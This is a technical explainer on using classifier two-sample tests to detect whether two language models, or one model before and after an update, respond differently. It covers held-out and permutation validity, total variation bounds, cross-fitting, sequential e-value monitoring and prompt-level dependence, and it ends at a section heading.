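# Classifier two-sample tests for telling AI models' outputs apart

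## Comparing two models as a test on two samples

A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) is a statistical test of whether two collections of data come from the same source. An analyst trains a classifier to tell the collections apart, then checks whether it is right more often than chance on items it wasn't trained on. With language models, the collections are responses from two models, or from one model before and after a change. The classifier, usually called the discriminator, predicts which model wrote each response. If its accuracy is reliably better than chance, the two models respond differently.

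A typical use of such a test is to detect an update to a model. Suppose a company builds a product on a language model that it reaches through an API, an interface through which programs send prompts and receive responses. The provider may fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) or quantize it (store its numbers at lower precision to cut costs) without announcing it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses two questions for the customer, whether the provider has altered the model it offers and whether the service changes over time. The customer cannot inspect the model, but can send it prompts and compare today's responses with earlier ones.

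### Why a benchmark score can miss a change

The usual check is to run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, before and after the update and compare the percentage correct. That percentage can stay the same while many individual answers change, because new errors and new successes cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports on 1,707 public evaluations of compressed models, which need less memory than the originals. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so about a third of the answers changed. Exact cancellation is more likely to happen by chance on such a short test. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026)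 calls these changes "churn" and measures them separately from the net difference in accuracy.

Benchmarks also cover little of what a model does. Gao and colleagues point out that auditors commonly use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token (a word or part of one). This checks only the top choice at each step, but users often let the model sample from other likely choices too. Short-answer questions are also a poor guide to how a model handles long tasks such as writing code or holding a conversation.

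Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two incidents in which its evaluations missed a decline in quality. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses. One of them occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a question in English might get a reply containing Thai characters. Anthropic acknowledged in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In April 2026, the company added a line asking for shorter replies to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, after weeks of testing had shown no regressions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them,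 and withdrew the line four days after its release.

Whether a two-sample test would have caught either change sooner depends on the prompts and the number of responses. But the test compares the responses themselves, so it needs no answer key and can detect a change that doesn't make any answer wrong.

### Response distributions and the vocabulary of testing

A language model usually gives different responses to the same prompt because it picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes. Its response distribution is the probability of each possible response to a set of prompts under fixed settings. These settings include the maximum length and the temperature, a number that controls how often the model departs from its most probable tokens. Changing the temperature therefore changes the response distribution, even if the model is the same. The choice of prompts also matters,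 since two models may respond alike to encyclopedia text and differently to requests for code.

Nobody can write out such a distribution in full. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and Gao and colleagues take 250 tokens as a common length for a long response. At that length, the number of possible responses to one prompt has more than 1,200 digits. An analyst has to work from samples, often a few hundred responses from each model.

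The null hypothesis is that the two response distributions, P and Q, are identical. A test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. (It is not the probability that the models are the same.) Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a significance level α, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below it.

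Such a test can make two kinds of error. A type I error is declaring a difference when P = Q, and a valid test keeps the probability of this, the false-alarm rate, at or below α. A type II error is failing to declare a difference that exists. Power is the probability of declaring a difference when there is one. A test that never declares a difference has no false alarms but also no power, so an analyst first fixes the false-alarm rate and then looks for the test with the most power.

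### The five steps

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure for two samples of equal size:

1. Pool the responses and label each one 0 if it came from the first model and 1 if it came from the second.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it at random into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train the discriminator on the training set. For any response z it outputs f(z), an estimate of the probability that the second model wrote z.
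4. Measure held-out accuracy. The discriminator names the second model when f(z) is above one half and the first model otherwise, and the test statistic is the share of held-out responses it names correctly.
5. Compute a p-value by comparing that accuracy with the accuracies that would occur under the null hypothesis.

The split makes the last step simple. If P = Q, a response contains no information about its label, and any pattern the discriminator found in the training set was an accident of that sample. The discriminator therefore labels each held-out response correctly with probability 1/2. With n held-out responses, the number of correct labels follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). This distribution does not depend on the kind of text or the design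 of the discriminator. Without the split, the argument fails because a flexible discriminator can memorise its training responses and score close to 100% on them even when P = Q.

Suppose an analyst collects 400 responses from each model and holds out 200 from each, for a held-out set of 400. The discriminator correctly identifies which model wrote 220 of them, an accuracy of 55%. Under the null hypothesis, the standard deviation of the accuracy is √(1/1600) = 0.025, so the result is z = (0.55 − 0.50)/0.025 = 2 standard deviations above chance. Only accuracy above one half counts as evidence against the null hypothesis, so the test is one-sided. The p-value is 0.023 using the normal approximation and about 0.026 using an exact binomial calculation. The analyst therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, but not at 0.01.

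The p-value depends on the amount of held-out data as well as on the accuracy. With 100 held-out responses, 55% accuracy would be only one standard deviation above chance. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, found the same effect when they trained a classifier to separate brain scans of dementia patients from those of healthy people. With 40 training scans, its accuracy was about 70% however many scans they tested it on, but the p-value fell from 0.17 with 10 test scans to 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40. They computed these p-values by permutation, reshuffling the labels many times, instead of from a formula. A small p-value can therefore come from a large difference or from a lot of data, so it helps to report the accuracy next to it.

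### What the accuracy measures

Held-out accuracy has a direct link to a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of responses. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all responses:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no response in common. Some papers leave out the factor of one half, which doubles every value.

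Now imagine a perfect discriminator that knows P and Q exactly. For each response it names the model more likely to have produced it. With equal numbers from each model, it is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(z), Q(z)). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, and the averages of P(z) and Q(z) sum to 1. The sum of the maxima is therefore 1 + TV(P, Q), which gives

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

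Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018), in *Mimic and Classify*, state the same result in terms of error and call it folklore.

Suppose the old model refuses a certain request 30% of the time and the new one refuses it 40% of the time, and otherwise both give the same stock reply. The total variation distance is then 0.1. The best strategy is to guess the new model after a refusal and the old model after a reply, which is right with probability ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.55. A distance of 0.1 therefore caps accuracy at 55%, however good the discriminator is and however much data it trains on.

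This ceiling is low for rare faults. One of the 2025 bugs at Anthropic initially sent 0.8% of the requests for one model to the wrong servers. If those requests were spread at random among all users, the distance between the response distributions before and after was at most 0.008, even if every misrouted response was nonsense. No discriminator could then have exceeded 50.4% accuracy on ordinary traffic. In the worst hour, the share of misrouted requests reached 16%, which raises the ceiling to 58%. The routing actually tended to send the same users back to the same servers, so some users saw a much larger change than average.

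A real discriminator is rarely perfect. Its accuracy margin, ε, is its true accuracy minus one half. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that 2ε never exceeds the total variation distance and equals it for the best possible classifier. In the worked example, the estimated margin is 0.05, which suggests a distance of at least 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.05. The true distance may be far larger if the discriminator missed most of the differences between the models.

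### The maximum mean discrepancy

The main alternative to training a discriminator is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a set of tests. It starts from a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two items, and combines three averages:

MMD² = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

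If P = Q, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the distributions differ in a way the kernel can detect, items resemble others from their own source more than items from the other source, and the result is positive. For text, Gao and colleagues use a kernel that counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel built from polynomials of degree two gives zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if their shapes differ, while for "universal" kernels the MMD is zero only when P = Q. A kernel chosen in advance needs no training, so every response can go into the statistic, whereas a discriminator needs part of the data to learn the relevant differences.

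### Origins

Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, described the idea to physicists and astronomers in September 2003. Classical two-sample tests work well on a single measurement but lose power quickly when each observation has many attributes, because any finite sample is then sparse. *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing* proposes pooling and labeling the two samples, training a classifier on them, and using its score to turn each observation into a single number. An ordinary one-dimensional test can then compare the two sets of scores. If the same data are used for training and scoring, the usual tables for that test no longer apply, so Friedman reshuffles the labels and retrains the classifier many times to see what scores arise by chance.

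In the same year, Golland and Fischl used classification accuracy as the statistic. They compared cortical thickness in 50 patients with dementia of the Alzheimer type and 50 people of similar age without it, and the method later became common in neuroscience. In 2016, Lopez-Paz and Oquab took up the strategy, which they still considered relatively unexplored. They combined the held-out split with the simple normal approximation, and used the test to judge images from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a discriminator. Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022), in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, object that the split keeps part of the sample out of the statistic, which is a problem when data are scarce, and that a count of correct answers can take only discrete values, which reduces the test's power.

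### What a failure to reject means

A p-value above α means only that one discriminator, trained on one set of responses to one set of prompts, did not detect a difference large enough to rule out chance. The two models may still differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab write "accept" for clarity, but note that this abuses statistical language and that they mean "fail to reject".

In the worked example, if the discriminator's true accuracy is 55%, a test with 400 held-out responses and α = 0.05 will miss the difference more than a third of the time. More data would help, but Friedman observes that null hypotheses are seldom strictly true, so a test with enough data will nearly always reject, however small the difference. For example, a provider that changes its hardware may alter some probabilities in the fifth decimal place, a difference few customers would care about.

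At a fixed sample size, a test can miss a difference between two models whichever statistic it uses. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that carries over easily to language models. Suppose we store 10,000 responses from a model and build a second model that replies by picking one of them at random. The second model has only 10,000 possible responses, so for long responses its distribution is almost as far from the original as a distribution can be. Yet if an analyst draws 100 responses from it, there is about a 60% chance that none repeat, and the sample then looks exactly like 100 fresh responses from the original model.

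## How held-out data and permutations control false alarms

A classifier two-sample test can use any discriminator on any kind of text and still keep its false-alarm rate at or below α. The proof needs only two conditions. The held-out responses must play no part in training or choosing the discriminator, and the responses must be independent of each other. (Responses that share a prompt are not independent and need a modified test.)

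### Why training accuracy is not evidence

Suppose two models are identical and an analyst has ten responses from each. The analyst tries 1,000 simple rules for telling them apart, such as "the second model wrote it if it has more than 80 words", and keeps the rule that gets the most responses right. Assume that each rule assigns half of all responses to each model and that the rules are unrelated. Any one rule then has a 0.13% chance of getting at least 17 of the 20 right, which is a training accuracy of 85% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 72%. On new responses, the chosen rule will still be right only about half the time, because the models are identical.

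Training a neural network is also a search through a very large number of rules, so we should expect high training accuracy whether or not the models differ. Testing the classifier on new responses solves this problem because those responses had no influence on the search.

### Deriving the binomial distribution

Once training is over, the discriminator is a fixed function, and the held-out responses are independent of it. Let a be the probability that it names the second model when it sees a random response. If P = Q, this probability is the same for both models' responses. The discriminator is therefore right about a response from the second model with probability a, and right about a response from the first with probability 1 − a. If a coin toss decides which model supplies each held-out response, the chance of a correct answer is

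½a + ½(1 − a) = ½.

Because a cancels out, the test remains valid even if the discriminator is badly trained or heavily biased. With n independent responses, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with success probability ½. This holds for every training set the analyst might have drawn, so it also holds overall.

In practice, an analyst usually holds out a fixed number m of outputs from each model instead of tossing coins. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019) show in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* that the number of correct answers is then the sum of two binomial counts, one for each model, with variance 2m·a(1 − a). This variance is largest when a = ½, where it equals the ordinary binomial variance of n/4 (with n = 2m). If the discriminator names the second model 90% of the time (a = 0.9), the variance is only 36% of that. Its accuracy then varies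 less around one half than the ordinary binomial distribution predicts, so the test's false alarm rate is below α.

The false-alarm rate can also fall below the analyst's chosen limit because the number of correct answers is a whole number. With 20 held-out responses, 14 or more correct answers would occur by chance 5.8% of the time, and 15 or more would occur 2.1% of the time. An analyst who wants a rate of at most 5% must therefore require at least 15 correct answers, which gives a rate of 2.1%.

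Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked the false-alarm rate by simulation, using the normal approximation. They drew both samples from the same normal distribution, with sample sizes from 25 to 10,000 and 100 repetitions at each size. The rates stayed at or below 0.05, apart from random variation. The proof is stronger evidence, because 100 repetitions can only measure the rate to within a few percentage points.

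### Unequal numbers of responses

The baseline accuracy is one half only when the held-out set contains equal numbers of responses from each model. If an analyst holds out 300 responses from the old model and 100 from the new one, a discriminator that always answers "old" is right 75% of the time. A binomial test against one half would then give a highly significant result even if the two models were identical.

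Hediger and colleagues correct this by computing the error rate separately for each model and averaging the two. If P = Q, the two error rates sum to 1 for any discriminator, so their average is one half however many outputs come from each model. A discriminator that always answers "old" has error rates of 0 and 1, so the corrected test rates it no better than chance.

Unequal numbers of responses can also hide a real difference. In the earlier example, the old model refuses a request 30% of the time and the new one 40%. With three old responses for every new one, a refusal still comes from the old model 69% of the time, so the most accurate discriminator labels every response "old". Its two error rates still sum to 1, and the test never detects the difference, however much data the analyst collects. Hediger and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the proportions are unequal, and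 that moving the discriminator's cutoff fixes it. Here, the discriminator could label a response "new" whenever the probability of "new" is above 25%, the new model's share of the data. It would then label every refusal "new", and its average accuracy across the two models would be 55%, the same as with equal numbers.

### The permutation test

Counting correct answers discards information about how confident the discriminator was. A score-based test uses that information by comparing the average scores of the two models' held-out responses. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) shows that the difference in averages is approximately normal in large samples, because the split makes the scoring function independent of the responses it scores. The test is one-sided because the discriminator was trained to score one model's responses higher.

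Permutation avoids the approximation. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, describe a cheap version that trains the discriminator only once:

1. Train the discriminator on the training set and make no further changes to it.
2. Score each held-out response once.
3. Subtract the average score of the first model's responses from the average score of the second's. This is the test statistic.
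4. Shuffle the model labels among the scores, keeping the number from each model the same, and compute the difference again. Do this B times.
5. Count the shuffles, T, in which the difference was at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (T + 1)/(B + 1).

If P = Q, the labels have no connection with the scores, so the real labelling is one of B + 1 equally likely labellings. The chance that its difference ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%. The added 1 in the formula counts the real labelling among the B + 1. Without it, the p-value could be zero, and the test would reject too often. The argument involves no approximation, so it holds even for very small samples. It also holds when the two samples differ in size, because every shuffle preserves their sizes.

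The analyst only shuffles numbers that are already computed, so a thousand shuffles take far less time than training. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues prove in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (2021) that both a permutation test and a faster normal approximation will detect a difference, given enough data, if the classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by a fixed margin.

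### A worked example with six responses

Suppose an analyst holds out three responses from each model. The discriminator gives the second model's responses scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first model's responses scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The second model's average is higher by 0.37. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores belong to the second model. Only the real labelling gives it a lead this large, and the next largest, from swapping 0.6 and 0.5, is 0.30. The permutation p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05.

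The discriminator also classified all six responses correctly, since it assigns a response to the second model only when the score is above one half. The binomial p-value for six correct classifications out of six is (½)⁶ = 1/64, or about 0.016.

Both p-values are valid, but they measure slightly different things. The permutation p-value is the probability that random labels would match the scores this well, with the six scores held fixed. The binomial p-value also includes the probability that three scores fall above one half and three below. If P = Q, that probability is at most 20/64, and the probability that the labels then match perfectly is 1/20. Multiplying 20/64 by 1/20 gives 1/64.

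The binomial test's p-value is therefore smaller because the test uses a cutoff of one half, which the analyst fixed before seeing the held-out responses. If every score had been 0.2 lower, the permutation p-value would still be 0.05, but the discriminator would have assigned five of the six responses to the first model and been correct on only four, giving a binomial p-value of 0.34. An analyst has to choose one test in advance, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false-alarm rate.

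### Training and testing on the same responses

Friedman's method uses every response for both training and testing, and retrains the discriminator for every shuffle of the labels. The discriminator overfits the shuffled labels as much as the real ones, so the comparison is fair.

If the discriminator is trained and scored on the same data, it must be retrained for each shuffle of the labels. If an analyst trains it once and then only shuffles the scores, the real labels have an unfair advantage, because the discriminator was fitted to them and not to the shuffled labels. Identical models would then often appear to differ. Even with retraining, a discriminator that memorises everything will fail to detect real differences, because it gets 100% accuracy for the real labels and for every shuffle, so the p-value is always 1.

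Retraining for each shuffle can be slow. If training takes a minute, 999 shuffles take almost 17 hours. Friedman notes that the test is valid with any number of shuffles, but that more shuffles increase its power, up to a point. Some tests based on nearest neighbours need no retraining because a formula gives the permutation distribution.

Hediger and colleagues use random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement, so about a third of the trees train without any given response. Those trees can score that response fairly, and the resulting "out-of-bag" error covers every response in the data. However, a response that one tree scores has helped to train other trees, so the errors are not independent and the binomial formula doesn't apply. They recommend shuffling the labels repeatedly and growing a new forest for each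 shuffle to recompute the out-of-bag error. In their simulations, this test had substantially more power than one based on a single train-test split.

### Cross-fitting and its hidden dependence

Cross-fitting is another way to use every response. In the simplest version, an analyst divides the data into two halves, trains a discriminator on each half, and uses each one to score the half it was not trained on. Rosenblatt and co-authors describe a similar practice as common in neuroscience and genetics, where researchers estimate a classifier's accuracy by cross-validation and test whether it is better than chance.

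The combined result can't be treated as if it came from one large held-out set, because the two results that go into it are not independent. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, explains that each result depends on all the data, since the discriminator is trained on one half and tested on responses from the other.

The effect can be so large that the two results always rise or fall together. Suppose the models are identical, and each discriminator learns only whether the second model's responses are longer or shorter on average. If the second model's responses happen to be longer in both halves, both discriminators learn "longer" and do better than chance. If they are longer in one half and shorter in the other, both discriminators do worse than chance.

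In large samples, if an analyst averages the two results and treats them as independent, the absolute value of the combined z-score has the same distribution as the larger of the absolute values of two independent standard normal variables. It exceeds 1.645 with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the combined score is positive half the time, so a test that should have a false-alarm rate of 5% has a rate of 9.5%.

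A recent central limit theorem by Fava justifies a normal approximation for averages over several splits. It allows models of any complexity, as long as the trained model converges to some limit as the data grow. But Fava warns that confidence intervals based on the theorem may fail in some cases, including some in which the trained model converges to a constant. This matters for two-sample tests because the ideal discriminator gives every response the same score, one half, when P = Q.

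Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, study cross-fitting in the closely related problem of testing whether labels drawn from a classifier's predicted probabilities can be told apart from real labels. Their statistic is the AUC averaged over the folds. They prove it is approximately normal if the discriminator is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one of n training items changes the discriminator's scores by less than about 1/√n. They also require that the scores keep varying from item to item as the sample grows. The discriminator in the length example is not stable, since one unusual response can reverse its rule.

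These conditions are hard to check for a large neural network, and the guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples. An analyst with few responses and a discriminator that trains quickly can avoid both problems by repeating the whole cross-fitting procedure for every shuffle of the labels.

### Testing for more than a tolerated difference

A tolerance test allows for differences too small to matter. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at most δ. Chen and Lei measure the difference by the AUC of the best possible discriminator minus one half, which lies between a quarter and a half of the total variation distance. No real discriminator can have a higher true AUC than the best possible one, so if the observed AUC is clearly above ½ + δ, the difference must be larger than δ.

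Chen and Lei suggest reporting the smallest tolerance that the data do not rule out, so that the analyst doesn't have to choose δ in advance. At the 5% level, this is

δ_min = AUC − ½ − 1.645 × standard error,

or zero if the result is negative. It is a lower confidence bound on the difference, and readers can compare it with whatever tolerance they think is reasonable.

The same reasoning works for accuracy. In the earlier example, the discriminator correctly identified 220 of 400 held-out responses. The lower 95% confidence bound on its true accuracy is 0.55 − 1.645 × 0.025, or about 0.509. Since the total variation distance is at least twice the accuracy margin, the analyst can be fairly confident that it is above 0.018. With the same 55% accuracy on 4,000 responses, the lower bound would be 0.537 for accuracy and 0.074 for the distance. Only the second result would convince a customer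 who tolerates a distance of 0.05 that the models differ by more than that.

A lower bound cannot show that two models are nearly the same, because a poor discriminator gives a low bound even when the models are very different. Shuffling labels also doesn't work for a tolerance test, which allows the models to differ slightly, because the labellings are then no longer equally likely. The analyst needs a confidence interval instead.

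### Choosing between splits and discriminators

An analyst who trains five discriminators and reports the one with the best held-out accuracy has used the held-out data to choose it. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The simplest remedy is to choose the discriminator using only the training set, for example by cross-validation. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that analysts can select models freely within the training set, since this doesn't use the held-out responses.

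An analyst who wants to try all five discriminators on the held-out data can multiply the smallest p-value by five. A less conservative method puts the five statistics on a common scale and uses the largest as the test statistic, both for the real labels and for every shuffle, so that choosing the largest affects the shuffled results in the same way as the real one. The shuffles require no retraining because all five discriminators were trained on separate data.

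Fava notes that different random splits of one data set can give very different estimates and change whether a result is significant. An analyst who keeps splitting until the p-value falls below 0.05 will often find a significant difference between identical models. Fixing the split in advance prevents this, but the result still depends on which split happened to be drawn.

Averaging over many splits reduces the role of luck, but the p-values all come from the same responses, so rules for combining them must allow for the worst possible dependence. One valid rule is to double the average p-value. If every split gave exactly 0.03, the combined p-value would be 0.06, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold even though every split met it. Fava instead averages the estimates themselves and models the dependence between them. He also provides a measure of whether the analyst has used enough splits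 for someone else, with the same data but different splits, to reach the same conclusion.

E-values are easier to combine than p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null, and rejecting it when the e-value reaches 1/α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they come from overlapping data, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) contrasts this with p-values, which typically need special corrections. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, an analyst could compute an e-value for each of 50 splits, average them, and reject if the average is at least 20.

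### Monitoring a model over time

A customer who wants to know when a provider changes its model has to test repeatedly. If the model never changes and the customer tests new data at the 5% level every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Adding each week's data to the old data and retesting also raises the chance of a false alarm. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary classifier tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, and that applying them repeatedly can inflate the false-alarm rate.

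Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, solve this with imaginary bets. The analyst starts with one unit of money and, for each new response, bets part of their current wealth that the discriminator will name the right model. If P = Q, the model labels are like coin tosses and the bets are fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the analyst can check the wealth after every response, for as long as they like, and declare a difference as soon as it reaches 20.

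The discriminator trains on each response only after the bet on it is settled, so it can learn from every response without betting on one it has already seen. The analyst can also change the discriminator's architecture partway through. Podkopaev and Ramdas size the bets according to the discriminator's past performance, which protects the wealth early on, when the discriminator has learned little. They note that their test remains valid if the data drift over time, whereas ordinary permutation p-values can lose their guarantee.

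Suppose a discriminator is right 55% of the time and the analyst bets 10% of the current wealth on each answer. A correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a wrong one by 0.9. The wealth typically grows by about 0.5% per response, so it takes roughly 600 responses to reach 20 times its starting value, not counting any the discriminator needs to become this accurate.

For each new batch of responses, Pandeva and colleagues train the discriminator on all earlier batches, then divide the probability it gives to the new batch's true labels by the probability from a constant guess. Suppose a batch has two responses from each model, and the discriminator gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.134, while constant guessing gives (½)⁴ = 0.0625, so the e-value for the batch is 2.15. The running product of the batches' e-values corresponds to the wealth.

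The experiments used simulated data, photographs of faces and handwritten digits, with 100 runs for each setting. The false-alarm rate stayed below 0.05. On the faces, ordinary classifier tests had more power with small samples, but the new test reached full power with less data. The comparison somewhat favours the new test, because the ordinary ones used only a seventh of their data for the final test. The new test generally needed fewer items to detect a difference with batches of 16 or 32 than with larger ones. Batches of eight sometimes reduced power, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

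Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, shows that for pairs with one response from each model, the best possible growth rate of the wealth per pair is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. He also constructs a test that achieves this rate in the long run for any P and Q. In the example with refusal rates of 30% and 40%, the best rate is about 1.1% per pair, so even an ideal test needs roughly 270 pairs for the wealth to reach 20. In his experiments, some earlier tests stopped sooner than practical versions of his test in certain settings. A test that allows stopping at any time by waiting for the e-value to reach 1/α also has much less power than a classical test when the difference is near the limit of what a fixed-size sample can detect.

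In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied betting to language models and added a tolerance. They score each response for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and train a small neural network to bet on the difference between the two models' scores. To tolerate a difference of up to ε (here a distance between score distributions, not the accuracy margin), they divide the wealth by exp(ε) at each step, so it grows only if the difference exceeds ε.

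With the test's tolerance set to zero, researchers ran it on versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and more heavily altered versions needed fewer samples. When the researchers compared each original model with itself using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 0.05. They ran only 24 of these comparisons per model, so this rate means at most one false alarm for each. The test detects only changes in the chosen score. If the score measures toxicity, a model that became worse at arithmetic but no more toxic would pass.

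## What changes when both models answer the same prompts

An analyst who compares two models usually sends both the same list of prompts, often several times, so the responses are not independent. A free shuffle, which moves the model labels among all the responses, can then miss real differences or detect false ones, depending on how the analyst assigned the prompts.

### Why responses to the same prompt are related

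Suppose a discriminator gives higher scores to longer responses. Almost any model will write at length about the history of Rome and briefly about the capital of France. If one response to the Rome prompt has a high score, another response to it probably does too. A simple model of this is

score = prompt effect + noise,

where every response to a prompt shares the prompt effect, and the noise is different each time. If both parts have variance 1, the prompt accounts for half the total variance, and two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

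*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Under this assumption, ten answers to one question are not ten independent draws from that population. Questions about the same text are not independent either. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

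### Swapping labels within a prompt

If two models have the same response distribution for every prompt, all the responses to any one prompt are independent draws from a single distribution, so swapping the model labels on those responses doesn't change the probabilities. But swapping labels between prompts can give one model both responses to the Rome prompt and the other model none, which can't happen in the real experiment.

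The analyst therefore trains the discriminator and scores the held-out responses as before, but shuffles labels only among responses to the same prompt, keeping the number from each model fixed. The permutation p-value is then valid for any test statistic and any number of prompts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the general version, called a local permutation test, for data that fall into groups. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, also shuffles only within groups when it tests whether the models differ at all.

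If each model gives one response per prompt, m prompts allow 2^m labellings. Four prompts are too few for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. Five prompts can give a p-value as low as 1/32, or about 0.031.

In the earlier example, a discriminator correctly identified 220 of 400 held-out responses. Suppose these came from 200 prompts, with one response from each model. On 140 prompts, the discriminator attributed both responses to the same model, so it got exactly one right. On the other 60, it attributed them to different models, so it got either both right or both wrong. If it got both right on 40 prompts and both wrong on 20, the total number correct is 140 + 2 × 40 = 220.

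Swapping labels affects the count only on those 60 prompts, and under the null hypothesis each of them is a fair coin toss. The probability of 40 or more heads in 60 tosses is about 0.007. The ordinary binomial test gave 0.026 for the same accuracy because it also allows for random variation on the other 140 prompts, where swapping labels cannot change the count.

### What a free shuffle gets wrong

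Suppose both models answer the same m prompts once each, and the test statistic is the difference between their average scores. Each prompt's effect appears once in each average, so it cancels in the difference. Only the noise remains, so under the null hypothesis the variance of the difference is 1/m + 1/m = 2/m.

A free shuffle separates the pairs, so the prompt effects no longer cancel. It treats every score as an independent draw with variance 2, which gives 2/m + 2/m = 4/m, twice the true variance. With many prompts, a test set to a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of about 1%. If within-prompt shuffling would detect a difference 80% of the time, free shuffling detects it only about 56% of the time.

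The error goes the other way if each model has its own prompts and answers each one ten times. With k prompts per model, the average score on one prompt has variance 1 + 1/10 = 1.1, so the difference between the models' averages has variance 2.2/k. A free shuffle treats the 10k responses from each model as independent, which gives a variance of 2 × 2/(10k) = 0.4/k. This is too small by a factor of 5.5, so the false-alarm rate of a 5% test rises to about 24%. With 100 responses per prompt, it rises to about 41%.

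Here the analyst must relabel all ten responses to a prompt together. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability, in contrast to within-block exchangeability, which allows swaps inside a block. Relabeling whole prompts is valid if the analyst assigned the prompts to the models at random. With three prompts per model, only 20 arrangements are possible, however many responses the analyst collects.

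Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, found the same problem in brain scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, the thickness or area of the cortex appeared to be related to height, weight or body mass index in four small brain regions. None of the four remained significant when the shuffles kept the family structure intact. In simulations, free shuffling raised too many false alarms when both the measurements and the variable being tested were similar within families. Shuffling restricted by family structure controlled the false alarm rate but had slightly less power when the data were independent.

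The factor of 5.5 is an example of the design effect,

1 + (responses per prompt − 1) × correlation,

which here is 1 + 9 × 0.5. Even a tiny correlation matters in large groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) computes it for the difference between two models' results on a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. Across nine pairs of models, the median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair it was 31.5, because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects.

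A free shuffle is valid when each response has its own prompt, drawn at random from a fixed list. This design is common, and Gao and colleagues define their test for it. Each prompt and its response form one independent observation, and the shuffle moves them together. An analyst who instead collects exactly ten responses per prompt from each model should shuffle within prompts.

The kernel that Gao and colleagues use compares a model's responses to the same prompt with each other, so it needs at least two of them. In *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024) also compare responses to similar prompts, so their test can work with one response from each model per prompt.

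### These prompts, or prompts of this kind

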